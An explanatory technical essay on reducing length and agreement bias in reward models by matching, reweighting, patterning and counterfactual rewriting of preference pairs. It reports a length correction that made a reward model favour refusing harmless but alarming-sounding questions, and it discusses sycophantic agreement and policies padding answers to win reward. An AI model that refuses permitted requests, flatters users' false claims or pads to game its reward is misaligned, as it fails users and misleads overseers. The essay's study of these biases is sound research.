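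Bu and colleagues got a less favorable result on WebGPT. Answers averaged 198 tokens from the starting model, 261 from the policy trained with the original reward model, and 125 from the policy trained with the balanced reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the balanced policy won 25% of comparisons with the original policy, tied 30% and lost 45%. Almost all of the deficit came from length-sensitive prompts, where it won 20% and lost 56%. It nearly matched the original policy on length-neutral prompts, winning 30% and losing 34%, with answers that were on average less than half as long.

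A policy that writes far less than its starting model suggests overcorrection, which also occurs in reward models not known to have been trained on length-matched pairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of answers to grade-school math questions while preserving their correctness. An older reward model based on DeBERTa rewarded the wordier versions, while some state-of-the-art ones penalized them. The study's standard is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never leads a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer. This also seems a sensible test of matching for math answers, because a reward model can fail it by penalizing wordiness as well as by rewarding it.

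### Balancing when most of the data will go anyway

Discarding pairs does little harm if a developer already plans to train on only a fraction of the data. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on a selected subset of pairs, each labeled for a single aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. They trained a small reward model to score each aspect, used the scores for the other aspects to estimate whether those aspects supported a pair's label, and kept the best-supported pairs for DPO. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings for four aspects, they kept 30% of the pairs.

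The small reward models could introduce length bias. If they score long responses higher, they will tend to support labels that favor the longer response, and the selection will pass this bias on to the DPO data. Without length corrections, the selection did strongly favor pairs with a much longer chosen response.

Zhang and colleagues therefore balanced the sample used to train the small reward models. They split the pairs for each aspect into those where the chosen response was at least as long as the rejected one, a share f₊, and those where it was shorter, a share f₋. The first group's share of the training sample is then

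e^(f₊/τ) / (e^(f₊/τ) + e^(f₋/τ))

where τ is a "balance temperature". Suppose the original split is 60 to 40. At τ = 1 the first group supplies 55% of the sample, and a higher temperature brings it closer to half. At τ = 0.5 the split stays at about 60 to 40. At τ = 0.1 the first group supplies 88%, so a low temperature makes the imbalance worse.

The sample contained 30% of the available pairs, so an exact balance would need 15% of the available pairs from each group, and the smaller group was easily large enough for that. The method is less strict than binning because it ignores the size of the length difference. If the chosen response is 200 tokens longer in half the sample and 20 tokens shorter in the other half, the groups are balanced, but chosen responses are still 90 tokens longer on average.

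Zhang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty proportional to the length difference. Removing the sampling and the penalty together weakened the results, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling. Removing only the penalty lowered one policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, from 13.8% to 11.7%, so the penalty evidently helped even with the sampling in place.

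### Why matching on agreement is harder

A developer could try the same procedure on agreement by discarding pairs until the response that endorses the user's view wins only half the time. This would require a classifier instead of a token count, since agreement can be as subtle as a missing objection. A more serious problem is that a 50% win rate is the wrong target.

Suppose each of 1,000 pairs has one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. If the agreeing response wins 640 pairs, matching discards 280 of those at random, which leaves 360 wins for each kind of response.

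| User's view | Agreeing response won, before → after | Correcting response won |
|---|---|---|
| Right (600 pairs) | 480 → 270 | 120 |
| Wrong (400 pairs) | 160 → 90 | 240 |

Discarding pairs lowers the agreeing response's share of wins from 40% to 27% when the user is wrong, which is an improvement. It also lowers the share from 80% to 69% when the user is right, so the remaining data trains the reward model less strongly to favor confirming a true statement. In three-quarters of the discarded pairs, the winning response agreed with a user who was right.

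Discarding pairs to equalize wins doesn't work for agreement, even if a developer first sorts the pairs by whether the user was right. In the 400 pairs where the user was wrong, the developer would have to discard 80 wins for the correcting response, which would raise the agreeing response's share of wins from 40% to 50%. Equal wins make sense for length because extra words are neither good nor bad in themselves, but endorsing a false claim makes an answer worse, so the agreeing response should usually lose.

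The developer could instead discard only the 160 pairs in which agreement with a false claim won. This requires judging whether every claim is true, and mistakes would remove many good pairs because users are right more often than they are wrong. If a classifier misjudged 8% of the claims at random, about as often as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' AI grader disagreed with people, it would remove about 147 of the 160 bad pairs, along with 38 in which the user was right and the agreeing response deserved to win. About a fifth of the discarded pairs would be good ones.

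Real classifier errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier may label a popular misconception as correct, just as users do, and so fail to remove the pairs affected by it. On contested questions, the developer also has to decide how much agreement is appropriate before counting any pair as biased.

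## Reweighting pairs instead of discarding them

Matching discards pairs that labelers have already judged, most of which contain some information about quality. Reweighting keeps every pair and can reach the same balance by changing how much each one counts in the loss.

### Stratum weights and effective sample size

A developer first sorts the pairs into strata, groups that share the same values of the features to correct. For length, the simplest version has two strata: pairs in which the longer response won and pairs in which the shorter one won. The developer then picks a target share for each stratum, and every pair in it gets the importance weight

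w = target share of the stratum / observed share of the stratum

If the longer response won 60% of the pairs and the target is an even split, its wins get a weight of 0.50/0.60, or 0.833. Wins for the shorter response get 0.50/0.40, or 1.25. The reward model then trains on the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, where both sums run over all the pairs:

loss = Σ w × [−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)] / Σ w

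Statisticians use importance weights to estimate an average for one population from a sample of another. Here the target population is a hypothetical set of comparisons in which length doesn't predict the winner. As with matching, the weights also remove any advantage that longer answers deserve.

Unequal weights also have a statistical cost, because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the result. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

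(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise estimate. For 1,000 pairs, it is 1,000 if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single pair has all the weight.

With two strata and an even target, the formula for the effective share simplifies to 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs in which the longer response wins. Weighting therefore leaves an effective 99% of the pairs in WebGPT, 96% in Stack and 93% in RLCD, while matching leaves at most 89%, 81% and 74%. The smaller stratum limits both methods, but weighting still uses every pair in the larger one.

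The 10-token bins used for matching can also serve as strata for weighting. If the longer response won in 300 pairs in one bin and the shorter response won in 200 pairs in its counterpart, weighting keeps all 500 pairs, with an effective sample size of 480, while matching would keep 400. Weighting still can't correct for an empty bin, because it has no pairs to weight.

### A correction for length when agreement also matters

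Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is longer, and one agrees with the user while the other disagrees.

| Winning response | Pairs | Weight, balancing length | Weight, balancing all four strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, agrees | 270 | 0.833 | 0.926 |
| Longer, disagrees | 330 | 0.833 | 0.758 |
| Shorter, agrees | 270 | 1.25 | 0.926 |
| Shorter, disagrees | 130 | 1.25 | 1.923 |

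The longer response won 600 pairs and the agreeing response won 540. Reweighting to balance length alone leaves an effective sample of 960 pairs, while discarding pairs leaves 800. After weighting, longer and shorter responses each have half of the wins, but a reward model trained on this data would still slightly favor length.

A Bradley-Terry model can give a response one bonus for being longer and another for agreeing. In 400 pairs, the longer response also agrees, and it won 270 times and lost 130, so the two bonuses add up to ln(270/130), or 0.731. In the other 600 pairs, the longer response disagrees, and it won 330 times and lost 270, so the length bonus minus the agreement bonus is ln(330/270), or 0.201. Solving the two equations gives a length bonus of 0.466 and an agreement bonus of 0.265.

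The weights lower the log-odds of a win for the longer response by ln(1.25/0.833), or 0.405, in both groups of pairs. The length bonus therefore drops from 0.466 to 0.060, while the agreement bonus stays at 0.265. The correction is too small because the developer calculated it from the overall win rate, which understates how much the labelers favored length. Longer responses won 60% of the time even though they usually disagreed with the user, which made them less likely to win.

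The agreeing response's win rate meanwhile rises from 54% to 56.25%. It won 45% of the pairs in which the longer response won and 67.5% of those in which the shorter one won, and weighting gives the two groups equal influence. The labelers' preference for agreement hasn't changed, but length partly hid it in the raw data because the agreeing response was usually the shorter one. A developer who tracked only win rates would conclude that the length correction had made agreement bias worse. That would be true for a model that could detect agreement but not length, because its agreement bonus would rise from 0.160 to 0.251.

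Balancing all four strata gives each a weighted total of 250 pairs. The longer response then wins exactly half the time whether or not it agrees, so both bonuses fall to zero. The effective sample size is about 883, while discarding pairs until every stratum matched the smallest in size would leave 520.

Removing both bonuses doesn't require an even split across all four strata. An even split also raises the share of pairs in which the longer response agrees from 40% to 50%, which affects neither bonus. A developer could instead balance the wins separately among the 400 pairs where the longer response agrees and the 600 where it disagrees. Both bonuses would still be zero, and the effective sample would be about 942 pairs.

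As with matching, equal wins are the wrong goal for agreement. Weights can aim for other targets if the strata record whether the user was right. In the earlier matching example, the agreeing response won 160 of the 400 pairs in which the user was wrong. To cut that share to 10%, a developer would give those 160 pairs a weight of 0.25 and the 240 pairs in which the correction won a weight of 1.5, and leave the 600 pairs in which the user was right unchanged. Someone would still have to check the users' claims, which is also the main difficulty of matching on agreement.

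### More features, emptier strata

Two features with two possible outcomes each make four strata, and five make 32. *Patterning in Practice* measures nine surface features, including paragraphs, bullet points, headers and refusals. These would make 512 strata, or 19,683 if a tie between the two responses counted as a third outcome. With 19,683 strata, the study's 74,508 training pairs would average fewer than four per stratum.

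Small strata get extreme weights. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 pairs into 32 strata and weights the strata equally. A stratum with only two pairs gets a weight of 15.6 per pair, and those two pairs alone reduce the effective sample size to 700 or less. If one of them has a wrong label, the mistake counts more than 15 times as much as it would without weighting. The developer can cap the weights or merge strata, but either choice leaves some of the bias in place.

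### Why a flexible network may ignore the weights

The two-feature model can't distinguish the 270 pairs in which the longer, agreeing response won from the 130 in which it lost, so its fitted bonus is a compromise between the two groups, and the weights determine its size. A large neural network takes the whole text as input and may be able to fit every label. If it does, no compromise is needed, and the weights may stop mattering.

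Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed this with image classifiers in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network called dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks could not be distinguished from unweighted ones. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels made little difference, because the networks could fit the wrong labels as well. Noise in preference labels would therefore not be enough to make the weights matter.

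Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained the effect theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, shrinks exponentially once an example is classified correctly by a wide margin. At that point, multiplying the loss by w is equivalent to shifting the example's score difference by ln w. A weight of 1.5 shifts it by 0.41, which matters when score differences are around 1 but hardly matters when they have grown to 20.

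Discarding images of one class had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The networks predicted that class less often, and weighting the loss didn't undo the change. This is an argument for matching over reweighting, at least if training continues until the model fits every pair.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attributed the problem to the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced it with a tail that shrinks polynomially, for example as 1/z, where z is the margin by which the model gets an example right. In the simplest case, with two examples that share no features, the margin then grows with the cube root of the weight. An example with a weight of 8 keeps twice the margin of an example with a weight of 1, however long training lasts. On two image datasets, the new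 loss improved test accuracy over weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9%. Discarding examples from the larger groups was also a strong baseline.

Stopping early is a simpler remedy, and it helped with both losses in Wang and colleagues' tests. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models early training in networks with more than enough parameters to fit the data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. The reward models in *Patterning in Practice* were trained for only one pass, so the limit is probably not a serious obstacle there, though it could become one in longer training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) also cites evidence that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

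### Patterning: weights based on measured effects

Stratum weights can only correct features that a developer has thought to measure. Patterning avoids this by estimating how each training pair affects the reward model's loss on a benchmark, then weighting the pairs to change that loss in a chosen direction. In *Patterning in Practice*, the researchers applied it to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model from Google, and to the Skywork preference data. The procedure had five steps:

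1. Train a reward model on the unweighted pairs.
2. Choose the quantities to change. The main experiment used the average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of *RM-Bench*, the benchmark that crosses correctness with style.
3. Run gradient descent with added noise around the trained model to sample slightly different versions that still fit the training data fairly well.
4. Record the losses of these versions on every training pair and every split, and use them to compute each pair's susceptibilities.
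5. Convert the susceptibilities into weights, and train a new reward model from the original starting point on the weighted pairs.

A susceptibility is an estimate of how a split's loss would respond to a little more weight on one pair:

susceptibility = −Cov(split loss, pair loss − average training loss)

The covariance is computed across the sampled versions. If the versions that fit a given pair unusually well also tend to do badly on the Hard split, the covariance is negative and the susceptibility is positive, so putting more weight on that pair should raise the Hard loss. The susceptibilities form a table with one row for each of the three splits and one column for each of the 74,508 pairs.

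Many different sets of weights would produce the same predicted change in three losses. The pseudo-inverse of the table picks the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the weights. Suppose there are only three pairs, with susceptibilities of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 for the Hard loss, and the target is to lower that loss by 1. The pseudo-inverse divides each susceptibility by the sum of their squares, 0.06, and multiplies it by the target, giving scores of −3.33, 1.67 and 1.67. Each pair's weight is then

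weight = 1 + α × score

where α sets the strength of the intervention. At α = 0.15, the weights are 0.5, 1.25 and 1.25. The pair that made the Hard loss worse now counts half as much.

The main target for the three splits was (2, −1, −2), which raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on the other two. The target raises the Easy loss because a preference for elaborate style helps on that split, and a model without this preference should be somewhat less accurate there.

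Some weights were negative, which the training objective can't use directly, so the researchers reversed the labels of those pairs and used the absolute values of their weights. This affected 5.3% of the pairs in the main experiment, so patterning also involves some relabeling. The theory describes only very small changes in the weights, but these changes were large. The weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and experiments are needed to determine whether the calculated direction still helps at that strength.

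### What patterning changed

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed relative to the unweighted reward model. RewardBench 2 is another reward-model benchmark, with different prompts. The first three rows are averages over five training runs, and the last is from a single run.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
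| Patterning, three losses, gentler | −6.8 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Patterning, fifteen losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −4.9 | −9.4 |

In the main experiment, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap between them, which reflects reliance on style, shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal, where style is equal, barely changed. The new reward model therefore relied less on style but was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This could still be a good tradeoff, because a policy in training can pad wrong answers as easily as right ones, which probably makes mistakes on Hard more dangerous than mistakes on Easy.

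The effect also varied greatly by subject, which an average over subjects hides. On chat prompts, Hard accuracy rose by 36 points and the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared. On code, neither changed by more than 0.3 points, and a gap of 44 points remained.

Longer chosen responses tended to get lower weights, but the correlation was only −0.23. Bullet points, numbered lists and headers correlated even more weakly with the weights, and these correlations nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. Patterning evidently acted on length more than on formatting, although *RM-Bench* varies both.

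The length-only experiment was meant to test whether a simple length correction could do as well as patterning. It made Hard accuracy (72.0%) much higher than Easy accuracy (46.3%), so it replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with one against them. However, its weights changed far more steeply with length than patterning's. Patterning's weights fall by about 0.13 on average for each extra standard deviation of length. The length-only weights fall by about 2.5 for pairs within one standard deviation of the average, and stay at 1 for the rest. At the upper edge of that range, the weight is about −1.5, so training would reverse the label and count the pair one and a half times. The stratum weights in the earlier example, 0.833 and 1.25, are much closer to 1.

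*Patterning in Practice* acknowledges that the researchers didn't tune this baseline. The result shows that one harsh length correction does badly, but not that patterning beats a sensible one. A fairer comparison would include stratum weights and a matched dataset.

### The damage to safety, and its source

The worst side effect of the main experiment was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In these comparisons, the correct response answers the question and the incorrect one refuses. Accuracy on the Easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

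Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had negative weights, so training had rewarded the refusal in those pairs. Other pairs with a similar length ratio averaged 0.56, so length accounted for about 60% of the reduction.

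The researchers then set the weights of those 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. Accuracy on the harmless questions fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard remained, at 14.6 points. This is good evidence that those pairs caused most of the drop. Any length correction risks a similar drop, because refusals are often short and a penalty on long answers can teach a reward model to favor refusing.

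A more detailed target also helped. The fifteen-loss version set separate targets for five categories of prompts, and the score on the harmless questions fell by only 1.7 points. But it lowered the RewardBench 2 score three times as much as the less detailed target did, and it reversed the labels of 18.1% of the pairs.

### When the benchmark supplies the target

The training data didn't include *RM-Bench* comparisons, but their losses determined the weights on the training pairs. The researchers also used accuracy on *RM-Bench* to choose the target and the strength, then reported accuracy on the same 1,327 prompts. The 14.2-point gain therefore shows that reweighting can move a reward model in a specified direction, but not how much style bias would fall on other prompts.

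Accuracy on RewardBench 2, the main outside check, fell in every version, though the drop was insignificant in the gentler one. The benchmark isn't fully independent, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. It also tests overall accuracy and wasn't built to isolate length, so a small drop doesn't show whether length bias fell, rose or stayed the same.

The fifteen-loss version may have overfit. It had the best overall result on *RM-Bench* and the worst patterning result on RewardBench 2, as one would expect if the weights had adapted to peculiarities of *RM-Bench*. Some *RM-Bench* categories were small, with only 129 chat prompts and 157 harmless questions. A simple test for overfitting would be to compute the weights from half of the prompts and measure the gain on the other half.

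The weights did transfer to other models. The researchers reused those from Gemma 2 9B to train three more reward models, without computing new susceptibilities. The gain on Hard was 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights therefore capture more than the quirks of a single trained model, though perhaps not much that applies outside the Gemma family. All these tests used *RM-Bench* again, so they don't establish how well the correction works on other prompts. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, but reusing the weights spreads that computation over several models.

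The same method could also target agreement bias, for example by using losses on more and less sycophantic data. *Patterning in Practice* suggests this but doesn't test it, and predicts that sycophancy will be harder to separate from real quality.

### Learning weights from trusted comparisons

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, by Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), also bases weights on measured effects, but measures them on a small, separate set of trusted comparisons. Their method, dataweighting, trains a reward model on weighted pairs, calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the final loss on the trusted set, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This calculation tracks each pair's effect through the steps of training, whereas patterning uses only versions of the finished model. Weights can't go below zero, so the method never reverses a label.

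In one experiment, the training data was 155,577 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and the trusted set covered science, math and coding. Dataweighting reduced the loss on separate test comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was only slightly better. In another experiment, the first few weight updates lowered the test loss, but the separate test set revealed that later ones overfitted the trusted set.

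One version of the method could also let a developer correct many related features at once without defining a growing number of strata. In this version, a formula with 4,609 adjustable parameters calculates each weight from numerical representations of the prompt and both responses. Driss and colleagues found that the formula did about as well as using a separate weight for every pair. It could also assign weights to new pairs, and weights learned with a half-billion-parameter model improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

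Driss and colleagues checked length in the pairs that rival methods selected, but didn't measure whether dataweighting reduced length bias. In the full Arena data, the chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3% of pairs. When a method called TracIn kept the 10% of pairs that it rated most useful for the trusted set, the figure was 80.6%. The paper's main text describes the skew as toward longer responses, but these figures show the opposite. A reward model trained on TracIn's selection had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. The check shows that a selection method with no explicit rule about length can produce a much larger length skew than the original data had, though it doesn't establish that length caused the poor result.

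Dataweighting can also preserve a bias that the trusted comparisons share. One of the trusted sets consisted of Chatbot Arena votes on expert-level prompts. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis, Arena voters' preference for validation was strongest on invalid moral claims. If the votes on expert-level prompts share this preference, weights that lower the loss on them will favor training pairs that reward agreement. To reduce agreement bias this way, a developer would need trusted comparisons in which someone had checked the user's claims.

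## Rewriting responses so that only one feature changes

Matching and reweighting can only use comparisons already in the dataset. If the longer response is also more thorough in nearly every pair, few pairs can teach a reward model to distinguish length from thoroughness. Developers can instead have a language model write responses that provide the missing comparisons.

The developer asks a language model to change only one feature of a response. The original and the rewrite then go into the training data as a counterfactual pair, with a label that doesn't reward the feature. For example, the model might pad the one-sentence exercise answer without adding information, and the developer would label the short version chosen and the padded version rejected.

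### What a reward model can learn from the new pairs

Suppose the longer response won 600 of 1,000 original pairs, and the reward model's only input is which response is longer. Its length bonus is then ln(600/400), or 0.41. Each new pair in which a padded version loses adds one loss for the longer response. After 200 such pairs, longer responses have 600 wins and 600 losses, and the bonus is zero. After 500, the bonus is −0.41, so the reward model is as biased against length as it was originally biased toward it. The number of new pairs therefore works like a weight, and a developer can easily add too many. Labeling the two versions as equal would avoid this risk.

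Rewriting can also change style, because language models tend to fix typos and tidy formatting without being asked. If every padded version comes from the rewriter and every short version is original text, the two differ in style as well as length. The 1,000 original pairs contain no rewritten text, so a length bonus of 0.41 still fits them best. A reward model that can recognize the rewriter's style can fit all the data by keeping that bonus and adding a large penalty for the style. It would then rank the new pairs correctly with its length bias unchanged.

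### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for their test pairs. The method measures how much a feature changes a reward model's score. A language model rewrites a response to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. The researchers average the difference in score between the two rewrites over many responses. They don't use the original's score, because the rewriter's unintended changes should mostly cancel out when both versions are rewrites.

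Reber and colleagues give the example of a short, mostly lowercase answer about the history of first-person shooter games. GPT-4o made it longer but also tidied the writing, which stayed tidier when GPT-4o shortened it again. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.117, the long version 0.155 and the new short version 0.147. Comparing the original with the long version suggests that length added 0.038 to the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007, so about four-fifths of the apparent benefit of length probably came from the tidying.

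Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from the same dataset with their scores. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher in five, by an average of 0.002. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but larger experiments also support using the second rewrite.

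In one of these experiments, the researchers added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its reward. But GPT-4o corrected the typos while changing the first word, so a single rewrite made starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward. The error grew with the number of typos. With two rewrites, the estimated effect stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues also tested leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect under RATE than in a simple comparison of average scores for long and short responses. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. A similar objection applies to the correlations Singhal and colleagues found, although their policies did learn to write longer answers. One of the reward models tested with RATE had been designed to reduce several biases of another, including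 length bias. RATE showed a smaller improvement on length than the simple comparison did, and a possible new penalty on complex answers.

For the estimate to be unbiased, the rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and may not remove the same thing when it shortens the answer again. In another of the eight examples, the original answer listed smaller size as an advantage of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened the answer, the final version still contained an added explanation that the drives suit compact devices.

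Some features are even harder to separate from content. When GPT-4o had to make a positive answer negative, it changed the description of a list of vegetables from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices," which reversed the factual claim as well as changing the tone.

### Training against five features

For their training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a simpler method, starting with pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response showed the feature they wanted to correct. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected response, and the chosen response remained the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature and used them to fine-tune four existing reward models. For lists and jargon, they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

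It isn't clear how they applied this selection rule to length. They counted the longer response in each pair as the biased one, and two responses rarely have exactly the same length.

These training pairs don't isolate a feature, because the chosen response was already better according to the original label. GPT-4o's style also appears only in the new rejected responses, so a reward model could learn to penalize it. But that would not explain the test results, because both versions in each test pair came from GPT-4o.

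The table shows the changes in percentage points. Skew is how often the models prefer the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often they disagree with the human majority.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
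| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. All of the improvement in miscalibration came from jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the other three features, miscalibration rose by 1.7 points.

For length, fine-tuning made the reward models choose padded answers less often, but there is no sign that they got better at telling which padded answers people dislike. Before fine-tuning, the models preferred the padded version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Fine-tuning lowered the models' figure to about 45%, which more than halved the gap. But miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, whereas reversing 15% of the models' choices at random would have cut it by about five, because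 people reject padding in about two-thirds of pairs.

Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the models already preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did and preferred lists about as often, but the new pairs still penalized both features. This explanation is plausible, but the intervals for both changes include zero, so miscalibration may not have really increased.

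Miscalibration is also a questionable measure of sycophancy because it counts the majority's choice as correct. If people are too easily flattered, a good correction should make the reward model disagree with them more often. Prompts with false claims would be a better test because researchers could check whether the reward model favors the correct answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness and fine-tuned reward models on the combined set. The models then preferred padding in 45.2% of pairs, almost the same as after training on length pairs alone. Skew toward jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. The average score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, fell by only about 0.9%. Adding a feature therefore requires only another batch of pairs, whereas reweighting needs many more strata. However,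 they didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear whether the policy's responses would improve.

### Editing length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used two kinds of rewriting. One changes a response's length and keeps its content, and the other changes its content and keeps its length. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won. Suppose that response A is long, response B is short, and A won. The procedure was roughly as follows:

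1. GPT-4o-mini writes several versions of A that keep its content but match B's length. It also writes versions of B that match A's length.
2. A reference reward model scores the original pair and the rewritten ones. If it prefers A to B but prefers B to the shortened A, its preference has flipped.
3. If more than half of the comparisons flip, the researchers conclude that the original preference depended on length. They add the flipped comparisons to the training data, with B labeled better than the shortened A.
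4. For these same pairs, they also add versions of A with altered content and unchanged length. The original A is always labeled better.

About 47% of the pairs met the test in step 3, and the final dataset had 412,286 preference pairs.

The new label for B comes from the reference model's changed preference, and nobody checks whether B is the better answer. If shortening A removed the information that made it better, preferring B to the shortened version is reasonable, but that preference doesn't show that the original one was biased.

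Kim and colleagues used a classifier to remove rewrites that did not preserve content. But they trained it on the same rewrites, assuming that every length edit preserved the content and every content edit changed it. The classifier therefore learned mainly to recognize which kind of instruction GPT-4o-mini had received. It accepted more than 99% of the length edits, which is weak evidence that those edits preserved the content.

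Some of the printed examples change more than the intended feature. An answer about a musician's albums begins "You're right," and one padded version begins "You're absolutely right," so an edit meant to change only length also made the answer more agreeable. Another length edit turned prose into a bulleted list. One content edit names hit songs that the original leaves out. The labeling rule still counts the original as better, although many readers would prefer the more detailed version.

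The table compares a 3-billion-parameter reward model before and after full fine-tuning on the new pairs. The first four rows are categories of RewardBench. The last row uses pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter response.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
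| Shorter response preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The strong preference for length did disappear, as the last row shows, but all the scores after fine-tuning are within three points of 50%, which is what guessing would give. Singhal and colleagues' balanced WebGPT model had the same problem. Results on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right, were mixed. The factuality score rose from 36.4% to 46.1%, while the math score fell from 35.0% to 24.4%.

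The policies did better than one would expect from these scores. The policy trained with the original reward model won 28.5% of comparisons with Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval. The one trained with the corrected reward model won 32.6%, and its answers were 45% shorter on average. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rates were 19.0% and 37.2%.

Short answers alone probably don't explain this result. A policy trained with ODIN, a method that gives the reward model a separate output for length, wrote slightly shorter answers but won only 11.3% of comparisons. But Kim and colleagues trained that policy with different software and settings, which may also have affected its win rate. A useful control would be a policy trained on the same reward model with a simple length penalty.

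### Editing the qualities that should count

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edited the qualities that a reward model should reward instead of the surface features it should ignore. In their method, Crome, a language model identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality or relevance, then rewrites answers to change one of these qualities at a time. Crome labels an improved version of a weak answer as better than the original, and a damaged version of a good answer as worse. The researchers keep the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

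This approach doesn't require a list of surface features. It also makes the rewriter's style a less reliable clue to the label, because the rewritten version wins in some pairs and loses in others. The style would still partly predict the label if the final data contained many more of one kind of pair than the other.

Improving an answer can also change its surface features. A clearer explanation may be longer, so training a reward model to prefer it can also teach the model to prefer length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore added pairs of responses labeled as equal. Reward models trained with any of the types of equal pairs they tried were more robust than those trained only on the improved and damaged answers. The researchers also warn that paraphrasing an answer to change only its style can accidentally change its content.

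Adding the full method's data, including the equal pairs, to UltraFeedback raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1% on safety and fell by one point on easy chat. A version of the model that reads both responses together was also tested on reWordBench, which makes changes that should not affect the meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. It beat the earlier methods on 21 of 23 types of change.

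Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new answers, and part of the improvement may come from its correcting factual errors that the smaller reward model would have missed. The gains were smaller but still clear when Gemma 3 27B did the rewriting. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that the method itself matters, but Gemma 3 27B is also much larger than the reward model, so it may have corrected such errors too.

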